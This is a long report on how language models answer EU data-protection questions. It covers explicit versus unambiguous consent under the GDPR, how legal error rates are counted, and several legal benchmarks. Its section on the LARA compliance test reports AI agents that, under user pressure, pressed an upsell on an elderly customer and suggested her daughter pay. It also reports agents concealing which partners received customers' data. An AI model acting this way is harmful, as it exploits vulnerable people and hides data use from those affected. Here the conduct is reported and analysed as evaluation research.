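- **Transfers abroad, Article 49(1)(a).** If a country outside the EU lacks adequate data protection and no other safeguard is in place, explicit consent can permit a transfer. The business first has to explain the risks.

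Other exceptions exist in each case. A hospital that treats a patient normally relies on the exception for medical care rather than on explicit consent, so the statement "health data always require explicit consent" is also wrong. But the exceptions for sensitive data are narrower than the six grounds for ordinary data. The Board gives the example of a company that needs a customer's eye prescription to make ski goggles with prescription lenses. If the prescription were ordinary data, the company could use it simply because it needs it to fill the order. Article 9 contains no such exception, so the company has to ask for explicit consent.

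The GDPR doesn't define "explicit". The Board explains that the word refers to how a person expresses consent and requires "an express statement of consent". Krog reaches the same conclusion from the word's ordinary meaning. Consent has to be stated in spoken or written words, and consent that a business infers from someone's behaviour isn't enough.

This statement is required in addition to everything in Article 4(11). An employee might sign a form that reads "I consent to the use of my medical records by my manager". The consent is explicit, but it is probably invalid because few employees feel free to refuse.

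A signature is the most obvious way to meet the standard, but a person can also complete an electronic form, send an email, upload a signed document or use an electronic signature. A business can also confirm consent in two stages, by asking for an email reply with the words "I agree" and then sending a link or code that the person uses to confirm.

The wording of the statement matters more than the technology. The Board accepts a screen with Yes and No boxes if the text is "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data", but not if it is "It is clear to me that my data will be processed". Someone who ticks the second statement confirms that they know about the processing, but not that they agree to it.

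Even the phrase "explicit consent" means different things in different EU laws. The 2015 directive on payment services allows a payment company to use personal data only with the customer's "explicit consent". In separate guidelines on that directive, the Board concluded that the phrase means agreement under a contract, which differs from explicit consent under the GDPR. A model that has learned the GDPR's meaning correctly could still misapply it to the directive.

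### Hard cases

The following table assumes that the person has a free choice and adequate information, so the only question is how they expressed consent.

| What the person does | Unambiguous? | Explicit? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a pre-ticked box as it is | No | No |
| Scrolls down a web page | No | No |
| Clicks "I agree" to a newsletter | Yes | Yes, if the text states what the person consents to |
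| Writes an illness on an optional form | Probably | No |
| Ticks "I consent to the use of my health data to plan my diet" | Yes | Yes |
| Says "yes" to a specific question | Yes | Yes, but the business has to be able to prove it |

A pre-ticked box is not valid consent because the user does nothing. Someone who leaves the tick in place may want the service to use their data, or may not have noticed the box. The EU's Court of Justice reached this conclusion in 2019 in a case about Planet49, a company that ran an online lottery with a pre-ticked box for advertising cookies. The wording next to the box makes no difference, however clear it is, because the company ticked the box for the user.

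The Board's position is that scrolling or swiping through a page is never a clear affirmative action, because nobody can reliably distinguish it from ordinary reading. The Board also objects that people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and it is hard to see how they could do so if they consented by scrolling.

Swiping a bar labelled "swipe left to agree" meets the ordinary standard for consent, because the person has no other reason to do it. It is less certain that the swipe can also count as explicit consent. If the screen displays a full sentence of consent, the person could adopt that sentence by swiping, just as they could by clicking. But the Board mentions gestures only in its discussion of ordinary consent, so a labelled box or button would be safer for a business that handles health data.

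Clicking "I agree" to a newsletter meets the ordinary standard of unambiguous consent if the person knows what the click means. An email address is ordinary personal data, so no stricter standard applies. If the button says "I agree to receive the newsletter at this address", the click probably meets the explicit standard as well. Clicking "Subscribe" under a short explanation would still be unambiguous, but the person hasn't stated consent in words. In either case, the company can't use the same click to cover its general terms and conditions.

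If the newsletter was for people with diabetes, it might need explicit consent instead, even if the sign-up button was identical, because the subscriber list could reveal information about health. The Court of Justice has interpreted health data broadly. In 2024 it held that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription.

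The standard way to obtain explicit consent online is to have people tick a box beside a statement about health data. Krog reads recital 32 as treating a tick in an empty box as a statement, so the tick and the sentence beside it together make an express statement. The Dublin nutrition coach's form had no such sentence. Clients filled it in deliberately, but the coach could only infer that they agreed. One unticked box beside a clear sentence would have made their consent explicit.

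A spoken "yes" can be both unambiguous and explicit, since "explicit" doesn't mean "written". In one of the Board's examples, a hospital gets explicit consent by telephoning patients to ask whether it may use their dental records for research and recording each patient's oral agreement. But Article 7(1) requires a business that relies on consent to demonstrate it. If a client says "yes, you can use my medical information" and nobody makes a record, the consent may be explicit but impossible to prove. A "yes" to a vague question such as "Is everything all right with the form?" would meet neither standard.

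### How the law came to use both words

The EU's previous data protection law, the 1995 Directive, already contained both words. It defined consent as a freely given, specific and informed indication of a person's wishes, and a separate article required the person to have given it "unambiguously". For sensitive data, consent had to be explicit. The Directive accepted unambiguous consent for data transfers to countries without adequate protection, whereas the GDPR requires explicit consent.

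The Directive didn't specify whether a person could consent by doing nothing, and some companies relied on default settings that users had to change if they objected. The European Commission wanted to end this, and in January 2012 it proposed a General Data Protection Regulation in which all consent had to be "explicit". The Commission's impact assessment, which the Board quotes, described the change as a clarification requiring methods that "leave no doubt" about a person's intention.

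*Explicit consent should only be required for sensitive personal data processing*, a report by Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a note from the Irish government, which chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2013. According to the note, most member states thought it "unrealistic" to demand explicit consent in every case. The Irish draft went back to "unambiguous" for ordinary data and kept "explicit" for sensitive data. The European Data Protection Supervisor had asked the legislators to keep the Commission's wording.

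The European Parliament sided with the Commission and kept "explicit" in the version it adopted in March 2014. The Council settled on "unambiguous" in June 2015, and negotiations between the institutions began the same month. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), dates from 27 April 2016 and uses "unambiguous". For more than four years, a writer could accurately have reported that all consent under the planned regulation would have to be explicit. Such articles are one possible source of the error in language models.

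The Commission did not get the word "explicit" into the final definition of consent, but it got much of what it wanted, because Article 4(11) kept the requirement of "a statement or a clear affirmative action" that its 2012 proposal had introduced. The law firm Bird & Bird concludes in its guide to the GDPR that the requirement of unambiguous consent changed nothing in practice, because the Directive had it too. The Board describes the ordinary standard of consent as higher than the one in the Directive. These assessments seem to conflict, but it helps to reconcile them that the GDPR kept the word "unambiguous" while making the text around it stricter and much clearer that silence is not consent.

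### How much the difference matters in practice

One can reasonably argue that the gap between the two standards is narrow. In 2013 the European Data Protection Supervisor stated that the EU's data protection authorities had always taken "unambiguous" consent to mean "explicit" consent, so silence could never be enough. In its impact assessment, the Commission also expected that replacing one word with the other would have no major impact on businesses. On a website, an empty checkbox next to a clear sentence meets both standards, so a company can use the same design for everything.

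A chatbot that tells a shop to get explicit consent for its newsletter can cause harm, even though this view treats the mistake as harmless because the shop does slightly more than the law requires. A shop that believed the advice might delete a mailing list whose subscribers had given valid consent years earlier, or abandon a simple, lawful sign-up form.

The Supervisor's statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because "explicit" had a different meaning in that debate. Under the 2012 proposal, a person could give explicit consent through a clear affirmative action. The Supervisor praised this flexibility and used "explicit" mainly to rule out silence. The Board now uses the word for an express statement and treats an affirmative action without one as ordinary consent. "Explicit" in the 2012 proposal was therefore close to what the GDPR calls "unambiguous", and this similarity doesn't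 show that explicit and unambiguous consent are similar under the GDPR itself.

The legislators also chose to use "explicit" only in particular provisions. If "unambiguous" meant the same thing, "explicit" would have no effect in Articles 9, 22 and 49. Krog makes the distinction the text suggests, between consent that a person states and consent that a business infers from that person's actions.

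Explicit and unambiguous consent differ little on a well-designed web form, but they differ widely where a business relies on conduct, as with a paper questionnaire, a gesture in an app or a conversation in a clinic. A chatbot that confuses the two terms could make mistakes in both directions. Demanding explicit consent for ordinary data is usually only somewhat inconvenient for a business, but accepting merely unambiguous consent for health data is more serious because it can leave the business with no lawful basis for using the data. Infringements of Article 9 also fall under the GDPR's higher tier of fines, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

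### Whether the Digital Omnibus changes the standards

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR. The part that postponed deadlines in the AI Act took effect in July 2026. As of early December 2026, the part on data is still a proposal, so the package has not changed the rules on consent.

The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has a position too. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), citing the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Parliament expects to adopt one in February 2027. Any part of the text could change before or during the negotiations.

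The main proposals concern when a business needs consent and how it may ask for it. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council would let websites use cookies without consent for six listed purposes, including measuring the audience for certain advertisements. If a visitor refused other cookies, the site would have to wait four months before asking again. The Council removed the Commission's plan to make websites obey consent signals from browsers. It kept the idea of letting developers rely on a "legitimate interest", another of the six grounds in Article 6, when they use personal data to build or run AI systems.

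None of these proposals redefines consent. In a copy of the GDPR that the law firm Osborne Clarke published with the Omnibus changes, the definition in Article 4(11) still opens with the same words, including "unambiguous". The Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, which contains one of the rules on explicit consent, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that those changes appeared to have been dropped from an early Council draft. For now, a correct answer about either standard still depends on the 2016 wording.

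## What counts as an error, and how law compares with other subjects

An answer about consent can name the right standard but cite the wrong article, or cite the right article but leave out an exception. Researchers differ on which of these mistakes make an answer wrong, and on what to count. Some count whole answers, others count the separate statements inside an answer, and the Purdue team counted claims on which a chatbot made an error at least once in five attempts. Depending on these choices, the same set of answers can have an error rate of 10% or 100%, so comparing law with other subjects requires first checking what was counted in each study.

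### Kinds of error

Suppose a gym member asks a chatbot how to find out what data the gym holds about them. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to a copy, and Article 12 normally gives the gym one month to reply. The chatbot's answer could be wrong in several ways.

| Error | What the chatbot might write | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | "The gym has three months to reply" | The normal limit is one month |
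| Invented source | "The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Keller v FitHaus*" | There is no such case |
| Real source that doesn't support the statement | "Article 17 entitles you to a copy" | Article 17 exists, but it is about erasing data |
| Omitted exception | "The gym must always reply within a month" | It can take two more months over a complex request |
| Refusal to commit | "This depends on many factors, so ask a lawyer" | The question has a clear answer, which the reply doesn't give |

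A model can state a rule correctly but cite an invented source for it. This mainly harms someone who repeats the citation, for instance in court. A real source that doesn't support the statement is harder to catch, because someone has to read the source to notice.

Models can do some of that reading. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court, each time with one claim about the decision, and asked whether the decision supported the claim, refuted it or didn't address it. Over 3,396 claims, the best models reached 97% accuracy. They were better at spotting claims that the decision contradicted than claims it didn't address. Plausible but fabricated citations caused the largest drop in accuracy. An AI model wrote the claims, so claims in real legal documents may be harder to sort.

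Omitted exceptions are difficult to mark consistently. No answer can list every exception to a rule, and an attempt to do so would be of little use to the person asking. The marker has to decide which exceptions matter for the question, and two competent lawyers may decide differently.

Error rates also depend on whether refusals count as errors. If Chen and colleagues had counted every answer that failed to refute the false claim in their single-question test, ChatGPT would have had 36 errors instead of 20, and Bard 34 instead of 32. The team also left out three other chatbots (BlenderBot, DialoGPT and GODEL) that had little to say on most questions. One reply to a question about the GDPR was "I don't know, I don't work for the government". But a refusal isn't always a failure. If the right answer depends on the country and the user hasn't named one, it's better for a chatbot to ask than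 to guess.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use much finer categories in *LexAgentHallu*, which tested AI agents on questions of mostly Chinese law. AI agents are systems in which a model plans its own steps and uses tools such as a search engine. Of the paper's 27 types of error, 19 are about the law, such as citing the wrong paragraph of the right statute, and eight are about the agent's procedure, such as misreading a search result. Mixing up "explicit" and "unambiguous" would fall under "conceptual confusion", one of the 19 legal types.

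Whether an answer counts as an error also depends on what it is supposed to match. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) distinguish answers that conflict with the user's prompt, with the model's training text and with the facts. If a question contains a false premise about the law, an answer that stays faithful to the question has to misstate the law. Dahl and colleagues measured only conflicts with the facts, which is also the most useful standard for someone who wants to know their rights.

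### How one wrong claim can mean 10% or 100%

Suppose the chatbot gives the gym member this answer, which contains ten claims:

1. You can ask the gym whether it holds data about you.
2. You can ask for a copy.
3. You don't have to give a reason.
4. You can ask by email.
5. The gym can ask for proof of identity if it reasonably doubts who you are.
6. The first copy is free.
7. The gym has three months to reply.
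8. It can take two more months if the request is complex.
9. It can refuse a request that is clearly excessive.
10. If it refuses, you can complain to the data protection authority.

Only the seventh of the ten claims is wrong, so the claim-level error rate is 10%. The answer-level error rate is 100% because the only answer contains an error.

More data doesn't remove the gap between claim-level and answer-level error rates. For example, two chatbots might each answer 100 questions with ten claims per answer. The first makes one wrong claim in every answer. The second gets every claim wrong in ten answers and makes no mistakes in the other 90. Both have a claim-level error rate of 10%, but the answer-level rate is 100% for the first and 10% for the second.

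Longer answers widen the gap between claim-level and answer-level error rates, much as repeated questions raised the error rates in the Purdue test. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance. A chatbot that writes long answers will therefore have a higher answer-level error rate than one that writes short answers with the same claim-level rate.

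A lawyer who checks every statement before using it will care most about the claim-level rate, which predicts how many statements will fail the check. The gym member is more likely to act on the answer as a whole, so the answer-level rate is closer to their risk. Neither rate measures how serious an error is. The wrong deadline could make the member wait two months too long before complaining, while a mistake about proof of identity might mean sending one extra email.

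Zhou and colleagues published both kinds of figure for 18 agent systems. Between 88% and 94% of runs contained at least one legal error, but the average run contained only 26% to 36% of the types of legal error that could have occurred in it. The first figure doesn't mean that agents nearly always get the law wrong, because it counts errors anywhere in an agent's working, even if the final answer was right. For the questions with fixed answers, the team also kept only those that six other models had failed on all four attempts.

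### When the answer key is open to dispute

An error rate is only as reliable as the answer key, and lawyers can disagree about the correct answers. One claim the Purdue team treated as false was that the GDPR treats pseudonymised data exactly like other personal data. Such data have codes in place of names, but the organisation keeps a separate list that links the codes to people. The European Data Protection Board's page *Anonymisation / pseudonymisation* contrasts this with anonymisation, which makes data unlinkable to any individual and takes them outside data protection law.

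A hospital might replace its patients' names with codes, lock away the list that matches codes to names, and send the coded file to a research company. Recital 26 of the GDPR treats pseudonymised data as information about an identifiable person if someone could use additional information to attribute them to that person. The hospital has the list, so it still needs a legal ground for using the file.

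However, using codes does help the hospital in some ways under the GDPR. Article 32 mentions pseudonymisation as a security measure, and Article 6(4) treats it as a possible safeguard when an organisation wants to use data for a new purpose. These provisions make the claim false. But if a chatbot had agreed with the claim in 2023 because pseudonymised data are still personal data, the Purdue team would have counted an error, even though the advice would have kept the hospital out of legal trouble.

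EU regulators took almost the same position as the imaginary chatbot. SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) reports that the European Data Protection Board's January 2025 guidelines classed data as personal if someone could use additional information to attribute them to an individual.

In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the question in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several of the people affected complained that nobody had told them, and the European Data Protection Supervisor agreed that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them.

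In *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises its ruling that pseudonymised data are not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If pseudonymisation effectively prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal data for that recipient. But the Court assessed the duty to inform from the SRB's point of view at the time the SRB collected the comments, so the duty applied whether or not Deloitte could identify the people who wrote them.

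The case arose under Regulation 2018/1725, which governs the EU's own institutions. Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that this regulation and the GDPR define personal data and pseudonymisation identically, so the ruling also matters for private companies.

Little has changed for the hospital, but the GDPR may no longer apply to the data held by the research company if the company has no realistic way to identify the patients. The Purdue claim is therefore still false, and more clearly so than before, but for a reason that was much less settled in March 2023. The paraphrases without "exactly", which were close to true on the regulators' reading, are now false for some recipients. A good answer today has to take account of who holds the data. Official guidance is also still changing. The Board put draft guidelines on anonymisation out for public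 consultation in July 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

An answer key can also contain plain mistakes. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 questions through several stages of expert review but later found that one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". All 15 models they tested failed the same five multiple-choice questions, which is a reason to check the questions themselves. The team classed one as ambiguous and traced the failures on another to a contested doctrine about when the law begins to protect life. A third was about an official resolution whose text the models didn't have.

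### Error rates from 2024 to 2026

The best-known early figures come from Dahl and colleagues. They picked US federal court cases at random and asked four models direct questions about them, from whether a case existed to what the court had decided. ChatGPT 4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models did better on newer cases and on cases from more prominent courts. They had no search tool, and hardly anyone has written about many of the cases in a random sample. The figures measure how well those models recalled case law, which is harder than explaining a well-known rule to a tenant.

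Magesh and colleagues then tested commercial legal research tools, which retrieve documents before they answer. Manrique and colleagues report that tools including Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered incorrectly between 17% and 33% of the time, although the sellers had marketed such tools as free of hallucinations. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in both studies, so these percentages are out of date.

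Recent models do much better on multiple-choice questions. Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025), in *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, gave ten models official practice exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which certifies people who work in privacy. On the 90-question exam on US privacy law, GPT-5 got 84 questions right (a 6.7% error rate), while Llama 3 8B, a small model with downloadable weights, got 57 right (36.7%). The models answered from memory, and their instructions mistakenly listed the GDPR among US privacy laws.

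Witherspoon and colleagues, at the company Superset Labs, conclude that the best models match or exceed human performance. They didn't test any people, but compared the models' scores with the exam's pass mark. The association sets that mark on a weighted scale it doesn't disclose, and they treat a score of about 83% as a certain pass. Seven of the ten models scored above that on the law exam. This shows that those models know enough to pass a test of this kind, which is less than they would need to know to advise a client.

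The same 15 models answered every question in the Colombian study, so the results can be compared across question types. No model had internet access. On the 305 multiple-choice questions, the error rate was 9.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 42.3% for Command R, the weakest model. On the 737 questions that the models had to answer in their own words, no model's average score for correctness was above 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

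That score is an average of partial credit, so it doesn't imply an error rate of 55%. Software compares each answer with an expert's reference answer. Three quarters of the score depends on how far the factual statements in the two answers match, and the rest on how similar the answers are in meaning. Suppose the expert makes four points, and the model makes three of them and adds three true points that the expert left out. The additions count against the model, so the factual part of its score is 2 × 3 / (2 × 3 + 3 + 1), or 0.6. Manrique and colleagues treat the average score as the share of right answers when they write that a strong model "may be correct on fewer than half" of its free-text answers.

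The share of answers counted as useful depends heavily on who marks them. In the study's second scoring system, an AI model marked answers against a checklist and rated 8.8% of a sample useful to a practising lawyer. As a check, the team had human experts mark the same sample without seeing the AI's ratings, and they found 41.8% useful. The sample included answers from all 15 models, many of them weak or old. The human and AI markers ranked the models in nearly the same order, so the study is better evidence of how the models rank than of how reliable each one is.

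Citations are easier to mark. The AI marker classified 5,140 references to numbered Colombian laws and rulings. It found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% cited a real source that didn't support the statement, and 1.6% cited a source that didn't exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B. GPT-5.4 was also the marker, but the human check found that it was harsher on its own answers than on other models' answers. In the checked sample, the human reviewers confirmed every bad citation it reported and found others it had missed, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher.

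Misapplied sources were 28 times as common as invented ones, so a user who checked only that a cited law exists would have missed nearly all the bad citations.

The models were worst at exact facts. Among the shorter free-text questions, average scores were lowest for naming the judge or court that decided a case (0.24) and confirming whether a rule exists (0.28). They were highest for explaining the distinction between two legal concepts (0.51), and a question about "explicit" and "unambiguous" consent would be of this kind. Questions about exceptions averaged 0.42. These scores depend partly on how the experts wrote their reference answers, but they provide no evidence that the models are especially weak at distinguishing concepts.

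The study also scored how directly each answer addressed the question, and across 11,055 answers, directness had almost no correlation with correctness (0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match). Asking a second chatbot is also of limited help, because when several models failed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The main results count different things, which the following table sets out.

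| Test | What the rate counts | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues: US federal cases, from memory | Answers | 58% | 88% |
| Magesh and colleagues: commercial research tools | Answers | 17% | 33% |
| Witherspoon and colleagues: US privacy law | Multiple-choice questions | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Manrique and colleagues: Colombian law | Multiple-choice questions | 9.5% | 42.3% |
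| Manrique and colleagues: Colombian law | Citations | 9.7% | 76.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues: mostly Chinese law, hard questions | Agent runs with at least one legal error | 88% | 94% |

The table can't be read from top to bottom as a trend, because the tests use different formats. A multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, so a model can recognise it or eliminate the others, and a guess succeeds one time in four. A model asked what an obscure court decided has to recall the answer without options. The best models of 2025 and 2026 are clearly good at recognising correct statements of law, with an error rate below 10% in two legal systems. Their error rate in ordinary advice is much less certain, and stronger models have appeared since these tests.

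### Whether law is the worst subject

A low score in law is weak evidence that language models are worse at law than at other subjects, unless the same models were tested on several subjects in the same test and marked in the same way. If one study finds a 10% error rate on Colombian law and another finds 5% on medicine, the difference could come from the models, the markers or the number of options per question.

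A difference in scores between subjects may still reflect how hard the questions were. An exam with easy law questions and difficult chemistry questions would make a model look stronger in law than in chemistry. It helps to compare the model's score in each subject with a human benchmark, such as the score a person would need to qualify.

MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test from 2024 that covers 14 subjects, supports the view that law is difficult for models. When the test came out, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 51% of the law questions correctly, compared with 73% of all questions and 79% in psychology. It scored 55% in engineering, almost as low as in law. Most questions have ten options, so guessing hardly helps. The law questions are largely in the style of the American bar exam, with a paragraph of facts and several answers that differ in their reasoning. They cover only a small part of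 law, and GPT-4o is long out of date, but the gap of more than 20 points between its law score and its overall score was too large to be due to chance.

The privacy exams give a different result. Besides the law exam, Witherspoon and colleagues used three others from the same association, on managing a privacy programme, privacy technology and AI governance. The ten models averaged 84.6% on law, 84.4% on technology, 85.4% on management and 89.0% on AI governance. They got 761 of 900 answers right on the law exam and 760 of 900 on the technology exam.

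| Model | Law | Technology | Management | AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.1% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 91.9% |

*Share of questions answered correctly.*

Law was GPT-5's best subject and the worst for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Most of these differences are small. Gemini's scores in law and technology differ by two questions out of 90, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's law score runs from about 86% to 97%. Some of the differences that stand out are in other subjects, such as Claude's low score in technology.

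These exams provide a human standard for comparison, because each is supposed to measure what a working professional should know. However, all four are about privacy, and the ones on management and AI governance contain a good deal of regulation, so they compare law with closely related subjects rather than with medicine or physics. They can show that law isn't always the worst subject, but not where it would rank among a wider range of subjects.

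Areas of law also differ from one another as much as some subjects do. In the Colombian multiple-choice test, the models averaged 81% on labour law and 71% on procedural and administrative law. The order changed when the models had to write their own answers. The group of questions on competition, consumer protection, data protection and intellectual property scored highest of the ten areas, at 0.45, and administrative law scored lowest, at 0.31. The rank of law among other subjects therefore depends partly on the mix of legal questions in the test.

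On US privacy law, the models scored highest on workplace privacy, averaging 95%, and lowest on state laws, averaging about 66%. These figures are approximate because the topic scores that Witherspoon and colleagues publish don't quite add up to their exam totals. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that the models were worse at matching rules to states.

Law was a weak subject for a leading model on a broad test in 2024. On narrower tests a year later, performance on law was level with technology and slightly worse than on management. The Purdue result, which showed the highest error rates in law, fits the 2024 finding better than the later one, but it rests on only 14 claims. These results don't support a general rule that language models do worst on law.

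### Knowing a rule and obeying it

All the tests so far measure whether a model can correctly state what the law is. Companies also use models as agents that send emails, search customer records and make sales. An agent can break a rule that it can explain correctly in a test.

Aithos, a foundation that studies how AI systems make decisions, published *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* in 2026. The paper introduces LARA, a test of whether AI models comply with EU law. LARA puts a model into a simulated workplace with tools such as email and a customer database, and gives it a task that it can complete only by breaking a particular provision. A second AI plays the user and keeps pressuring the model. Three AI judges then compare the conversation with the text of the provision and decide whether the model complied. Human reviewers, including lawyers, corrected the verdicts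 where necessary, and the AI verdicts matched theirs 96.7% of the time.

The first round tested 12 models on ten scenarios, four based on the GDPR and six on the EU's AI Act, in more than 3,000 runs. Average compliance ranged from 7% to 54%, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring highest. The one European model, from Mistral, scored 12%. MolTrust (2026), a company blog, reports that by June a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, led the public ranking with 63%.

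In one scenario, an elderly customer contacts a company because she is worried about routine messages from her device. The company has told its AI agent to try to sell upgrades to everyone. Every model tried to sell her one, and Claude Opus 4.7 suggested that her daughter might help pay for it. The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age-related vulnerability in ways that cause significant harm, and the judges found a violation in every run.

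LARA measures how easily someone can lead an agent into illegal conduct, on purpose or by accident. Its percentages aren't error rates on legal questions, and they don't predict how often agents break the law in ordinary use. Aithos acknowledges that nobody told the agents to follow the law and that the AI playing the user was built to wear down resistance. That AI could also read the tested model's internal reasoning.

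The answer key is also open to dispute in another scenario that every model failed, in which a team leader asks for an overview of staff engagement based on workplace communications. Aithos treats this as a breach of the AI Act's ban on inferring employees' emotions. But in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and not the analysis of written text. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and Aithos may be right about the Act, but a lawyer could defend the models' conduct if the communications were ordinary emails.

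LARA also can't show why an agent broke a rule, because it doesn't first test whether the agent can state the rule. The model may have lacked knowledge of the provision, missed that it applied, or put the company's instructions first. Some transcripts suggest the last explanation. In a scenario about a financial app, the company instructed the agent never to disclose which partners received customers' data. Claude Opus 4.7 questioned these instructions in every run but still followed them in 8% of runs.

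*EU-Agent-Bench*, another test of agents under EU law, comes closer to separating ignorance of the law from disobedience. It also tests agents that are given the relevant legal text and an instruction to comply. If an agent still breaks the rule, the reason can't be that it lacked the text. An improvement would be harder to interpret, since either the text or the instruction could have caused it.

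## Whether context-dependent terms cause the errors

Chen and colleagues suggested that legal words with context-dependent meanings caused the high error rates they found in law. For that to be right, four things have to be true:

1. Models make more errors on legal questions than on other questions.
2. The legal questions they miss contain more context-dependent terms than the ones they get right.
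3. A model that meets such a term falls back on its usual meaning.
4. Supplying the right meaning removes the error.

In the consent example, a user asks whether consent under the GDPR must be explicit. The model takes "explicit" in its everyday sense of "clear", and consent does have to be clear, so the model answers yes. If the prompt also explains what explicit consent means in the GDPR and when it applies, the model answers no.

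Researchers have tested the third and fourth premises directly, but on contracts and made-up vocabularies rather than statutes. The data on the first premise are mixed, and there are almost none on the second. This gap matters because evidence for the third and fourth premises can show only that a context-dependent term can cause an error. Such terms might still cause only a few of the errors that models make on legal questions.

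### The questions that models miss

In 2024, law was a weak subject for a leading model, but a year later, results on privacy exams were about as good in law as in technology. It is therefore uncertain whether language models make more errors in law than in other fields. Even if they do, other fields also have context-dependent terms, such as "string" and "cookie" in computing. These terms could explain a higher error rate in law only if they were more common or more misleading there, and nobody seems to have measured whether they are.

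Testing the second premise would require counting how many missed and correct answers depend on a context-dependent term. Suppose 40 of 100 legal questions depend on such a term, and a model misses 12 of those 40 and six of the other 60. Such terms then matter in 12 of the 18 missed questions (67%) but only 28 of the 82 correct ones (34%), as expected if the premise is true. Sorting the questions would take the most work, because nearly every legal question contains some legal term, and a lawyer has to decide each time whether the answer depends on it.

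No such count appears to exist for legal questions, and the indirect evidence doesn't favour the premise that context-dependent terms cause the errors. Only one of the five GDPR claims that Chen and colleagues quote is about a legal term with a near-synonym. In the Colombian study, questions about the distinction between two legal concepts had the highest average score among the shorter free-text questions, but we would expect a low score if the premise were true.

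Wu and Xiao also tried adding definitions to two existing sets of contract tasks. In one, a model judged 3,060 statements against contracts, and definitions raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 82.2%, a net reduction of about one error in 17. In the other, the task was to extract clauses from contracts, and definitions changed the score by at most 0.3 points. Missing definitions therefore seem to explain few of the errors on those tasks. Wu and Xiao point out that finding a clause depends on what the clause says, not on whether a case falls inside a defined term, so the result may not carry over to questions about someone's rights.

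### Familiar words with new meanings

The main evidence for the third premise comes from vocabularies that Wu and Xiao made up for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Before generating any text, they sorted the terms into three classes: common words with a new meaning, invented words, and common words with their usual meaning. A model then wrote multiple-choice questions, each about one use of a term. As a hypothetical example, the trading desk might use "anchor" for a client whose orders it fills first. A question could describe two orders that arrive together, one from an anchor, and ask which the trader should fill first.

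Two models answered 456 of these questions without seeing the definitions.

| Kind of word | GPT-6-astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 4.2% | 14.8% |

*Share of questions answered wrongly.*

The rarity of the words doesn't explain the error rates. If models did worst on the words they had seen least in training, the invented words would have had the highest error rate, but theirs was in the middle for both models. Rarity can't explain the difference between the first and last rows either, because the words in both are common.

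The most informative comparison is between redefined and invented words. The model lacks the definition it needs in both cases. It has to work out an invented word from the surrounding text, whereas a redefined word also has a familiar meaning, which is wrong in this context. That wrong meaning seems to have raised the error rate by about 24 percentage points for GPT-6-astra and 19 for DeepSeek. The missing definition alone had a much smaller effect, since error rates were only 8 to 11 points higher for invented words than for words with their usual meaning.

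Attributing these differences to the terms assumes that the questions in the three classes were otherwise equally hard. The 44.2% error rate comes from 156 questions about redefined words. On a larger set of 461, DeepSeek got 168 wrong (36.4%), which narrows its gap with invented words to about 11 points but doesn't change the order of the classes.

The evidence that models fall back on a word's usual meaning is indirect. Wu and Xiao did not classify each wrong answer by its cause, so they infer the fallback from the pattern of errors. The premise also assumes that a model has a settled usual meaning for each word, as some American judges have hoped. Judge Kevin Newsom, for example, asked language models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case. But Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Prompting from the bench* that training on huge amounts of text doesn't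 adequately prepare models for this kind of analysis. If a model's reading of a word changes with the phrasing of the question, its errors will be less regular than the premise suggests.

### Errors that repeat

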